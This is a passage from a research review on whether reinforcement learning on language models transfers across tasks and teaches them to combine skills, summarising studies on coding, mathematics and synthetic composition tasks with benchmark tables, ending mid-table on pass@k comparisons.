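TI_g = 100 × ΔR_g / ΔR_math

The copy trained with reinforcement learning had an average relative gain of 176% in mathematics and 52% on tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. Its index for those tests is therefore 29. The copy trained to imitate long reasoning has an index of −41, because it got worse at all four tests. Its score on instruction-following fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, which would be a serious loss in engineering, where much of the work is meeting stated constraints.

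The index is less useful for other kinds of reasoning. It divides by the mathematics gain, which inflates the result for a model that learned little mathematics, so the copy that imitated short solutions gets 741.5. One planning test also dominates the average, because the base model scored so low on it (10.7%) that even a small improvement is a large relative gain. The paper reports indices of 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for imitating long reasoning, but its test scores give about 84 and 86. Without the planning test, the average relative gain on the other three is 26% with reinforcement learning and slightly below zero with imitation.

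The individual scores are more informative. On contest programming, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the score from 29.7% to 40.6%, while imitating long solutions lowered it to 21.9%. This supports Lambert's view, although contest programming is among the kinds of programming closest to contest mathematics.

To see which skills survive such training, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, wrote separate problems for calculating, listing every possible case, stepping through a process, recalling facts and spotting errors in a faulty solution. Reinforcement learning kept the five skills fairly balanced. Imitation left them uneven. A 4-billion-parameter copy trained by imitation became about three times as good as the base model at spotting errors in mathematics, but worse at listing cases and stepping through processes, and finding a bug needs all three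 skills. Bai and colleagues took their 14-billion-parameter models from Huan and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent. Even the copy trained with reinforcement learning gained little outside mathematics. The problems also don't show whether a model can combine the skills, because they test each one separately. Testing that takes artificial tasks.

### Is it the method or the amount of practice?

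These comparisons may have been unfair to supervised fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning uses many attempts at each problem, while the fine-tuned copy often gets a single solution. In November 2026, Hou, Zhang and colleagues removed this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, using mathematics problems and a 7-billion-parameter model.

Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on twelve tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did worse. It nearly caught up when Hou and colleagues matched the number of correct attempts used in reinforcement learning, about 39,000. When they also added 98,000 incorrect attempts to match the total number of attempts, fine-tuning did about as well as reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on a mixture of 90% solutions from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10%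 from a larger model did better still.

So the advantage in the earlier studies came at least partly from the amount and source of the practice. Larger sets of solutions included more of the rarer methods, and Hou and colleagues found that the model used those methods more often on the other tests too. But this doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary, since imitation worked best in their experiment when most of the text came from a model that had been trained with reinforcement learning.

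Formatting probably inflates these numbers as well. On one broad multiple-choice test, the original model scored 9.2%, no better than guessing among ten options, and 45.7% after reinforcement learning in mathematics. That training can't have added knowledge of law or biology, so the original model must already have been able to answer many of the questions but failed to give its answers in the required format.

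### A learned habit against a hand-built procedure

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two ways of getting a model to check its work. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, OpenAI built a system called o1-ioi by giving o1 extra training on programming problems and adding a procedure for generating and selecting programs. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. It also generated test inputs, grouped programs that gave the same outputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs. It scored 213 points out of 600, compared with about 156 for 50 programs picked at random.

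OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a general model with more reinforcement learning and no hand-built procedure. It scored 395.64 with 50 submissions, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The earlier model, o1, had a Codeforces rating of 1673. Extra programming practice raised that to 1807, the hand-built procedure raised it to 2214, and o3 reached 2724.

In place of the procedure, o3 used a check it had learned in training. When a problem's answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, ran both programs on small random inputs and compared the results. Nobody had written this step into its instructions. Reinforcement learning can evidently produce a useful engineering practice that people would otherwise have to build into the harness.

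Comparing o3 with o1 is not a clean test of transfer, because OpenAI has not said how much of o3's training was programming, and that training used far more computation than o1's. OpenAI also cites o3's gains on SWE-bench Verified as evidence that reasoning skill extends from contests to real software. That may be true, but a model trained on both kinds of task would show the same gains.

### 1,700 coding tasks, six benchmarks

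Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) published the most detailed experiment on work that resembles an engineer's job, in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They gave Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter coding model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, one round of reinforcement learning on 1,700 tasks written by experts. Of these, 1,000 required changing a real repository and 700 required producing something on the command line. Hidden tests or checks graded every attempt.

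The reward for a repository task combines two sets of tests:

R = G × (requested checks passed / requested checks in total)

G is 1 if every test of the existing behaviour still passes and 0 otherwise. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 requested checks and breaks no existing tests gets a reward of 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing tests gets 0. Command-line tasks have no tests of existing behaviour, so their reward is the fraction of checks passed.

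Partial credit matters because the model learns only from differences in reward within a group of attempts. With all-or-nothing rewards and a 10% chance of success per attempt, all eight attempts in a group get the same reward 43% of the time, and with a 5% chance this rises to 66%. With partial credit, a nearly finished job gets a higher reward than a poor one even when no attempt succeeds.

Mehta and colleagues then tested the model on six benchmarks before and after training. Two of the benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon, used harnesses that were not part of the training.

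| Benchmark (tasks) | Main difference from training | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (731) | New instances in a familiar format | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE (113) | Larger features | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89) | Unfamiliar harness | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 (74) | Harder and longer tasks | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
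| Terminal-Bench 4 (66) | A revision of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon (20) | Much longer jobs, unfamiliar harness | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

All six scores went up, but each comes from a single run of the trained model, and the intervals for three of the gains include zero. The evidence is much stronger when the results are combined. Counting the two related versions of Terminal-Bench once, the average gain is about 7 points, with an interval of 3 to 11. The model therefore almost certainly improved, but the size of the gain on any one benchmark remains uncertain. Mehta and colleagues' run of the untrained model on DeepSWE scored 26.5%, while the public leaderboard gives 31.0% for the same model and harness. This 4.5-point difference between two measurements of an unchanged model is almost as large as the whole gain on SWE-Bench Pro, though scores on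 SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 tasks, should vary less than scores on DeepSWE, which has 113.

The SWE-Marathon result would matter most if it held up. Its tasks require complete systems, such as a working copy of an existing product, and experts estimate that some would take a person up to 400 hours. No training task was that long. But the number of tasks solved rose only from one to five, out of 20. If training had made no difference, a gap that large in either direction would appear about one time in eleven. The result justifies repeating the experiment with more runs, but it is too weak to establish that practice on shorter tasks carries over to very long ones.

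The evidence on harnesses is thin for similar reasons. One of the two tests with an unfamiliar harness is SWE-Marathon, and the other takes its "before" score from an outside organisation. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on another coding model, warns that a model trained in only one harness often learns that harness's conventions. For example, it may rely on the harness to tell it when to stop and reflect. KAT-Coder's developers therefore trained it in several harnesses. Mehta and colleagues used only one, but it was a bare command line, which has few conventions to learn.

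### Four mistakes that the trained model avoided

Mehta and colleagues read pairs of runs in which the original model failed a task and the trained model solved it. They found four recurring mistakes in the original model's runs.

- *Losing a requirement.* One task listed 20 requirements, and the eighteenth asked for two functions to be part of a particular object. The original model wrote both functions correctly but put them elsewhere in the file. It passed 121 of 137 tests, and the other 16 all looked for the functions where the instructions had said they would be. The trained model passed all 137.
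- *Testing only what it had built.* A programming language needed default values for both named and unnamed functions. The original model handled the unnamed kind and wrote tests only for those, and all its tests passed. The trained model started from the named example in the instructions and then looked for other variations that might fail.
- *Breaking something that worked.* A website's pages jumped about as they loaded, and the task was to stop this without changing what visitors saw. The original model stopped it partly by deleting two components. Before editing anything, the trained model listed what had to stay.
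- *Checking against its own assumption.* The original model decided that a two-dimensional physics problem was really one-dimensional, and tested its solver on data it had made under the same assumption. The trained model chose a two-dimensional solution, worked out which input would produce it, and checked whether its solver recovered it. The check revealed an instability, which it fixed.

The second mistake resembles what went wrong in AgentSWE, where models building new agents mostly stopped testing once the two visible examples worked. Mehta and colleagues' training tasks had no visible tests of the requested behaviour, so a model had to work out from the instructions what the hidden tests might check, and it received more reward when it did this well. Training may therefore be able to correct this kind of weak testing.

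### Is it a way of working or new knowledge?

Mehta and colleagues conclude that what transferred was a way of finishing work rather than domain knowledge, most of which the model already had. The original model's failures on DeepSWE fit this conclusion. Of its failed runs, half passed at least 86% of the tests for the requested behaviour, and 84% broke nothing that had worked before. A model that can build nearly all of a feature probably has the knowledge to finish it.

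The small amount of training also supports the view that the model came to check its work more often. The run comprised about 14,000 attempts, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero, and each attempt produced only one number as its reward. That seems too little information to teach a model much about hardware or differential equations, neither of which was among the training tasks in the form the benchmarks used. A modest change in how often the model checks its work would take far less information.

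The transcripts are weaker support than they appear, because they all come from tasks that the trained model solved and the original had not, where the trained model will naturally seem to have done something right. Mehta and colleagues did not count the four mistakes across all runs, or report whether the trained model made new mistakes on tasks that the original had solved. The evidence of near misses also comes only from DeepSWE. On Terminal-Bench 3, the original model solved one task of 74, and nobody has shown that it was close on the others. Practice on 1,000 real repositories could also have taught the model practical knowledge, such as what maintainers usually test for.

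The experiment also didn't train a second copy of the model for comparison, either by imitating solutions to the same tasks or by reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks collected from GitHub, so we can't tell whether the experts' tasks were better than cheaper ones. All three researchers work for Surge AI, which supplied the tasks and has an obvious interest in the answer. They did report the wide intervals and fixed the choice of final model in advance, which makes deliberate selection less of a worry. But an outside group should repeat the experiment with the missing comparisons.

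A better test of the "way of working" explanation leaves software engineering out of the training. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The share of runs in which it ran a formal test nearly doubled, and its code changes were shorter and closer to the developers' own.

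The office tasks contained no code to fix, but they penalised similar mistakes. In one of Ritchie and colleagues' examples, a model has to review a company's software subscriptions. A list from the finance department's workbook looks complete but leaves out everything that employees bought on their own cards. A model that learns to look for such gaps might well also look for the untested case in a program. The experiment is the best evidence here that practice in one field can improve work in another. However, it also comes from Surge AI, and Ritchie and colleagues call it a hypothesis that the improvement is linked to the tasks' length and structure. General practice with tools could explain part of the gain, since both kinds of work involve calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next.

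To separate knowledge from habits, researchers could give the original model the relevant facts for each task, as Zhou and colleagues did with textbook problems. If it still failed, missing knowledge would not be the reason. They could also give it a checklist based on the four mistakes. If that worked as well as training, the habits would be easy to instil without training. But Suri and colleagues tried to make models plan by instructing them to, and failed, which suggests that a checklist might not work as well.

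### Between checkable and open-ended work

In all the experiments so far, task B had an automatic check, such as a known answer or a set of tests, but much engineering work has none. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested transfer between checkable and open-ended tasks in both directions. They also varied the questions a model practises on separately from the kind of reward it gets, though the two usually change together.

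Researchers trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter base model on 5,000 questions each. The questions came from contest mathematics, a mixture of mostly scientific subjects, or ordinary conversations. The reward came either from a checker that compared the final answer with a reference or from a reward model, a second language model trained to predict which responses people prefer. The reward model had no access to reference answers.

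| Practice questions and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Short programs (HumanEval) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Mixed subjects, checker | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Mixed subjects, reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

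Every kind of practice improved results in mathematics and programming by roughly the same amount. Conversation practice worked almost as well as mathematics practice, even in mathematics, except on the hardest contest problems, where training with the checker kept a small advantage. Open-ended answers, however, improved a great deal only when training used both the reward model and suitably open questions. Another model trained with a checker on 46 times as many questions scored only 30.3%.

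These results only partly support Lambert. Practice on checkable problems did improve open-ended answers, but the improvement levelled off far below what direct practice achieved. The results are also a reason for caution about the other experiments. If conversation practice helps with mathematics as much as mathematics practice does, the gain probably comes from abilities that a small base model had but seldom used, and that nearly any reinforcement learning brings out, rather than from transferred mathematical skill. This is close to the claim that such training only sharpens the base model. Formatting was not the main cause here, since only 1.8% of the original model's answers on MATH500 were correct but badly formatted, and most of the gain came from fewer reasoning errors.

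The order of training also mattered. When Yin and colleagues trained a model on conversation and then on mathematics with a checker, its score on open-ended requests fell from 61.2% to 52.2% during the second stage. Training on mathematics first gave the best mathematics scores of any 4-billion-parameter copy, but only 48.8% on open-ended requests. A skill gained at one stage can therefore fade during the next, even when the two don't seem to conflict.

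The "open-ended" tasks here were chat requests, with answers scored by another language model. A second judge model gave much lower scores, but the conversation-trained copy still led by a wide margin. Neither set of scores shows whether the answers would satisfy an engineer reviewing a design. The models also answered in a single turn, without long reasoning or tools.

### From these models to the best ones

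Apart from Kimi K2.7 Code, the models in the transfer experiments had between 1.7 and 122 billion parameters, and several were base models never trained to answer questions. Such models can improve a lot just by learning to answer. After practice on only 1,000 conversation prompts, the score of Yin and colleagues' model on short programs rose from 58.5% to 83.5%. Frontier models made such gains long ago, so the percentages in these studies probably overstate how much a leading model would gain from practice in an unrelated field.

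Kimi K2.7 Code is a better stand-in for a frontier model, but Moonshot had already trained it heavily for coding, so Mehta and colleagues measured only what 1,700 tasks could add to that training. The original model tended to stop just short of finishing, which might be a gap that Moonshot happened to leave in its training. A model from a lab that had already rewarded complete work might gain much less.

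Nobody outside the labs knows whether transfer grows or shrinks when reinforcement learning runs hundreds of times longer. More practice could strengthen habits that are useful everywhere, as o3's second programs suggest, but it could also fit a model more narrowly to the kinds of tests it practises on. The leading labs also train on many fields at once, so one field may affect another quite differently than it would in a small experiment with a single field.

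The experiments also did not test the kind of transfer that matters most for engineering outside software, since none trained a model only on code and then had it design a circuit, a structure or a battery system. SimuVerity's tasks would suit such a test because they come with a simulator and automatic grading. A lab could test a model on them before and after a training stage that contained only software, and train a second copy on something unrelated to measure how much training of any kind helps.

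## Experiments with artificial tasks: can models combine separately learned skills?

The best agent in SimuVerity often built a system from the right parts but failed to make them work together. To find out whether training can teach a model to combine what it knows, researchers need to know what the model has practised, and only the labs know this for commercial models. Researchers therefore invent tasks using made-up operations with meaningless names, which are very unlikely to have appeared in any model's training data. They can teach a model each operation separately, leave combinations of them out of training, and then test whether the model can work those out.

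### What counts as composition

Composition means solving a task by combining skills, with the result of one step feeding the next. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it with a dependency graph. Each node is one use of a skill, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second step needs the first step's result.

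One of their examples starts with the list [1, 2, 3] and gives three instructions: insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0, and insert 5 at position 1. Positions count from zero, so the list changes like this:

[1, 2, 3] → [1, 2, 4, 3] → [2, 4, 3] → [2, 5, 4, 3]

The graph is three nodes in a row. Each operation is trivial, but the model has to apply it to the current list, which the question doesn't show. A model that deletes first but makes no other mistake ends up with [2, 5, 3, 4].

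He and colleagues distinguish three shapes of graph. The simplest is a chain that repeats one skill, such as ten insertions. The second is a chain that switches between skills, like the example above. In the third, the work splits into branches that later merge. In EngiBench's drone question, for example, the model works out the energy for each leg of the trip separately, then adds the two results. When it adds them, one is some way back in its working.

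### Functions nested deeper than in training

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them names like func_16. One removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another appends the string's mirror image. In the first stage of training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned what each function does on its own. After that, it saw only the functions' names and had to predict the result of applying one function to the output of another. For example, removing the repeated letter from "tiheass" gives "tiheas", and appending the mirror image to that gives "tiheassaehit".

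In the second stage, one copy of the model practised single functions with reinforcement learning and another practised nested pairs. The test used functions that neither copy had practised in this stage. The copy trained on single functions got about 90% of single-function problems right, but fewer than 25% of pairs and almost none with three functions. Ordinary slips can't explain that. If each function went right 90% of the time, three in a row would go right 0.9³ = 73% of the time. (The real figure should be somewhat lower, because intermediate strings can be longer than the ones the model practised on, but it shouldn't be near zero.)

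Practice on pairs raised the model's score on three nested functions from about 5% to 30%, and on four from 1% to 15%, although it had practised neither depth. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to pairs produced almost no improvement on deeper nesting. On five nested functions, a copy trained on a mixture of single functions and pairs outscored its starting model by 4 points when each had one attempt, and that lead grew to about 25 points when each had 1,024.

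Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify a model's wrong answers on three-function problems. Before the model practised on two-function problems, most of its errors came from ignoring all but one function or misreading how the functions were nested. Afterwards, it had learned to carry out a plan. It never ignored the nesting, and most of its remaining errors were mistakes within a single function.

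The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Yuan and colleagues taught the model the basic arithmetic by imitation but gave it no reinforcement learning on Countdown. Without string practice, it solved 17% of three-number puzzles. This rose to about 20% after practice on single string functions and to 35% after practice that included pairs. With four numbers, even the best copy solved only about 6%. A copy with the same string practice but no preparation for Countdown failed completely. Skill at combining can therefore transfer to an unrelated task, but only if the model already has that task's basic skills.

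### Some combinations are harder than others

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained three small Qwen models on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers. The models solved 68 to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41 to 45% of six-number puzzles at least once in 32 attempts. But a longer puzzle may only need more of the same steps. To test new combinations at a familiar length, Park and colleagues removed from training every puzzle of the form A/B + C and all four-number extensions of that form.

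The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned to produce these forms anyway. It could already write them before reinforcement learning, but very rarely did so for a puzzle that needed one, so it mostly learned when to use them.

The shape of the solution mattered even when the number of steps stayed the same. For example, the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 can make 24 as 8/(3 − 8/3), but a model writing this from left to right has to write "8 divided by" before the complicated part. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model offered a solution of this form, with division as the last operation and three numbers to its right, it was correct 61% of the time. It was correct 77% of the time with the three numbers on the left, and 88% with two on each side. The figures for the 7-billion-parameter model were 80, 83 and 91%, so the gap was smaller in the larger model. A copy trained by imitation learned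 the forms in a different order, which suggests that the puzzle alone does not explain the difficulty.

### Three linked problems after training on two

String functions and number puzzles are far from the tasks people need done. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) built combined tasks from ordinary mathematics problems. In one example, the first problem asks for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The answer is 7. The second problem is to simplify an expression containing the number 1. A language model links the two by calling the first answer X, replacing the 1 with Y, and adding the sentence "Y is 6 less than X". The model solving the combined task then has to finish the first problem before it can do the second.

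Xu and colleagues trained models of four sizes with reinforcement learning, either on single problems or on linked pairs, and then tested them on chains of three:

| Model size (parameters) | After training on single problems | After training on linked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The single-problem copies did far better here than Yuan and colleagues' single-function copy did on three functions. This is as expected, because ordinary mathematics problems already take several steps and the models had been trained on a great many of them. Some of the gain in the last column probably comes from familiarity with sentences like "Y is 6 less than X". But training on pairs also raised the average score on six ordinary tests of mathematics and other subjects by 3 to 11 points.

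Two further runs with the 4-billion-parameter model show where that gain comes from. Training on single problems gave an average of 28.1%, and training on the same number of linked pairs gave 30.3%. The average was 24.8% when Xu and colleagues pasted two problems together without linking them, and 28.0% when they linked the problems but supplied the intermediate value. So the model benefited only when it had to work out the first result and use it in the second problem.

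### Skills that did not add up

Published three months before Yuan and colleagues' paper, *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had reached a much gloomier conclusion. Its researchers used reinforcement learning to teach a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model two mathematical skills at a time, and withheld every problem that needed both. For example, the model practised finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial. The test then asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. (They factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.)

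Training often brought the separate skills above 69%, but it did not improve performance on this combination and improved it only a little on most others. The two best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points. Those gains shrank when Sun and colleagues replaced one of the practised skills with a similar one, so the gains depended on the particular skills.

These combinations demand more than nested functions do. A nested function states the order of the steps, whereas the polynomial question requires the model to notice that factoring can be used on polynomials as it is on whole numbers. That is closer to having a new idea than to passing a result from one step to the next. Sun and colleagues deliberately chose such problems and excluded any that a model could solve by applying one skill after the other. In at least one setting, the model also never mastered both skills. Its score on pattern-matching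 problems rose only from 6% to 22%, so its failure there is weak evidence about whether models can combine skills they have learned.

Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, trained tiny 45-million-parameter models from scratch to control everything the models had seen. The models learned two operations on five-character strings. One replaces every character according to a fixed table, turning TSKE3 into 4EUOT, and the other moves the first character to the end, turning 4EUOT into EUOT4. In pretraining, the models saw each operation applied twice in a row, but never one followed by the other.

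These models scored 0% on the mixed tasks. They still scored 0% after reinforcement learning, even when it used the mixed tasks themselves, because there were no successes to reinforce. When mixed tasks made up 2.5% of pretraining, accuracy reached 75%, and reinforcement learning could then add up to 10 points. That 2.5% was still a substantial amount, about 1.7 million of the 67 million pretraining examples.

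### Practising the parts and practising the whole

A study by He and colleagues compared the two kinds of training, using lists and other common data structures. The researchers trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on single operations, such as one insertion, and another copy on whole sequences of operations, for the same number of training steps. They trained both copies on short problems and tested them on longer ones.

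The copy that practised single operations usually got better at them but hardly improved on sequences, while the copy that practised sequences improved on both. The difference was modest when the sequence only repeated insertions and larger when insertions and deletions alternated. Two other models, from the OLMo and Llama families, showed the same pattern on alternating operations. The difference was largest when branches had to merge. Every copy did the single steps of that task almost perfectly, but as problems grew, the score on the whole task fell quickly to nearly zero for the copy trained on single steps. The other copy scored much higher, though its score also dropped sharply on larger problems.

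Sequence training includes more operations in each training step, so the comparison isn't quite even. But extra practice can't explain the result with merging branches, where both copies had already mastered the single steps. He and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to accumulating errors and to intermediate states that single-step practice seldom covers. They also tested sequence-trained models on tasks that needed an entirely new skill, and found only modest gains.

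He and colleagues saw the same asymmetry in a small trial with requests to call software tools, a task closer to an engineer's work. However, the combined requests needed several parallel calls, which need not use each other's results. By their own definition, that is more like doing several tasks at once than composition.

### Does the model need to have seen combining before?

Reinforcement learning on pairs was enough in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, but *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) describes a case where reinforcement learning was not enough. The task was arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 11 and arbitrary symbols stand for the numbers, so a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model couldn't rely on sums it remembered. Two copies of the model first learned to imitate worked solutions, but only one copy's examples included two-part problems, in which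 the second part uses the answer to the first. Both copies then did reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts.

The copy that had seen two-part examples improved substantially. The other didn't improve at all, although it had learned the separate skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends the ability to combine skills but doesn't create it, and acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

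A second experiment in the same paper looked at how models choose between methods. A problem in this arithmetic may ask for a result or for an unknown starting number, and the model can work forwards or backwards. A copy trained only on backward solutions scored 24.5% on longer problems before reinforcement learning and 50.8% after it. A copy trained on both methods, used at random, improved from 47.0% to 95.7%, mostly because it learned which method suited which problem. Here too, reinforcement learning improved the model's use of methods it already had, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not see it produce a new one.

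The main results look less contradictory when sorted by how much combining each model had met:

| Experiment | Combined tasks before reinforcement learning | Combined tasks during reinforcement learning | Result on combined tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, single functions | None added | None | Near zero on three functions |
| Yuan and colleagues, pairs | None added | Two functions | 30% on three functions |
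| Sun and colleagues | None added | None | Little or no gain in most settings |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, without examples | None added | Three to five parts | No gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues, with examples | Two parts | Three to five parts | Substantial gain |
| Ni and colleagues, without exposure | None at all | Two operations | 0% |

Even where the experiments added no examples of combined skills, the Llama and Qwen models had already read much of the web, which is full of people using one result to get the next. Only Ni and colleagues' models had never seen their two operations combined.

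Every experiment in this table that left combined tasks out of both stages had poor results, so the conflict is between the second row and the fourth. The difficulty of the practice problems may explain it. Yuan and colleagues started with two-part problems, some of which their model could already solve, so the training had successes to reinforce. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with problems of at least three parts, which a model without any example to follow may never have solved. Their first stage also made 20 passes over 2,048 solutions in a few fixed layouts, whereas Yuan and colleagues made two passes over about 116,000 solutions that the model had written itself. The narrower training could have weakened the model's general ability to follow instructions with several parts. Nobody has tested either explanation. Repeating Krishnamurthy and colleagues' training with two-part problems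 at the start of the reinforcement learning would test the first.

Other results fit the table less well. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs that simulate bouncing objects, with each family of problems adding a single complication, such as gravity or a rotating box. The model could then solve problems that combined complications, which it had almost never solved before. The use of code may explain the difference, since a program can describe two effects separately and leave the computer to calculate how they interact. The model still scored near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, as Sun and colleagues' work suggests it would.

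Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills at greater depth. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, found that it couldn't in program-writing tasks with models of up to 32 billion parameters. In their experiments, supervised fine-tuning taught models to combine skills, and a handful of examples was enough if no shortcut could solve them, while ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts had no effect. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, found the opposite in a system of symbol-rewriting rules. Their model had learned only chains of simple rewrites, and reinforcement learning let it solve problems that it had previously rarely solved even with many more attempts. The two groups used different tasks and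 models, and no experiment has yet shown which difference matters.

### What to expect in engineering work

If these results carry over to engineering, a lab can't make a model good at it by training the model separately to read logs, write tests and edit files. The model would have to practise whole jobs in which each of these steps depends on the one before. Mehta and colleagues' gains from training on complete coding tasks are consistent with this, although they did not train a second copy of the model on the separate skills alone.

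The Countdown result also implies a limit on transfer between fields. A model that has learned from software tasks to carry results forward should do better in any field whose basic operations it knows, but not in others. This would be consistent with EngDesign, where reasoning models did no better than chat models on analog circuits. Merging is probably another weak point and may partly explain the poor scores on SimuVerity, although faulty knowledge of the individual parts could produce the same scores.

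These results are weak evidence of how far the best models can go. The models in these experiments had between 45 million and 32 billion parameters, and most were trained on a few thousand to a couple of hundred thousand problems. Models that can complete day-long software tasks evidently combine steps, so a score of 30% on three nested functions is a poor guide to their limits. The 0% that Ni and colleagues found is an even poorer one, because every commercial model has seen skills combined during pretraining. Their result is relevant only to combinations so unusual that the model never produces a working one.

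The tasks are also easier than engineering because they usually specify the graph, meaning which skills to use and in what order (for example, "insert, delete, insert"), and have a single correct answer to check against. An engineer who has to find out why a pump vibrates starts without a list of steps, and may discover halfway through that the steps they chose were wrong. Of the studies here, OMEGA comes closest to testing whether a model can find the structure for itself, and it has the weakest results.

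### Letting the harness divide the work

A harness can do some of the combining for the model. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses string functions like those of Yuan and colleagues, but adds a controller, a simple program that gives the model one function at a time together with the values the model has already worked out. The controller takes over only the job of tracking where the model is in the chain. It never runs a function or supplies a correct intermediate value.

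Yuan and colleagues' single-function model failed on tasks with three functions mainly because it ignored or misread the nesting, and a controller would remove both problems. At 90% accuracy per function, the model might then solve up to 73% of these tasks without any practice in combining functions, compared with about 30% for the copy that practised pairs but had no controller. The 73% is only a calculation, and it assumes that the model does as well on intermediate strings as on the ones it practised. Still, a model can score low on combined tasks despite having skills that it could use with a better harness.

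A controller of this kind passes on values without checking whether they are right. MarkovSim's harness had the model check each operation before adding its result to the simulation, which may partly explain how Claude Sonnet 4.5 got through dozens of dependent steps. But the harness also came with a procedure for a well-understood kind of analysis. On an unfamiliar job, an engineer or the model itself must draw the dependency graph before a harness can follow it.

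## Comparisons with the base model: new ability or better use of old knowledge?

Yin and colleagues' model got better at mathematics by practising conversation, so reinforcement learning may mostly bring out what a model could already do. A score from one attempt per problem can't show whether this is true, because it rises both when a model learns to solve new problems and when it more often solves those it could already solve. Researchers therefore give a model many attempts at each problem, before and after training, and compare which problems it solves at least once.

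### One attempt or 128

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's score is the average over its problems. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and after training it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 45%. With 14 or more attempts at each problem, however, the base model scores higher than the trained one. With 128 attempts, the base model scores 99.9% (1 − 0.95^128) and the trained model scores 50%.

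An engineer who has to check every design by hand would do better with the trained model, while one with a reliable automatic check and the money for 128 runs would do better with the base model. Training did not enable the model to solve any new problems, and it lost the ability to solve one that the base model could.

Researchers don't know p, so they make n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate

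pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. With eight attempts and two correct, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four contain only failures, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70 = 79%. When k equals n, one correct attempt is enough for a problem to count as solved, so scores for large k depend heavily on rare successes.

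### Where the curves cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison mostly with models that other groups had trained and released. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and a Llama model (8 billion) against versions trained with RLVR, using six benchmarks that ranged from school word problems to the AIME. They also tested two programming models and one that solves problems that include pictures.

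The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and tested it on 821 competition problems that they had kept out of training:

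| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
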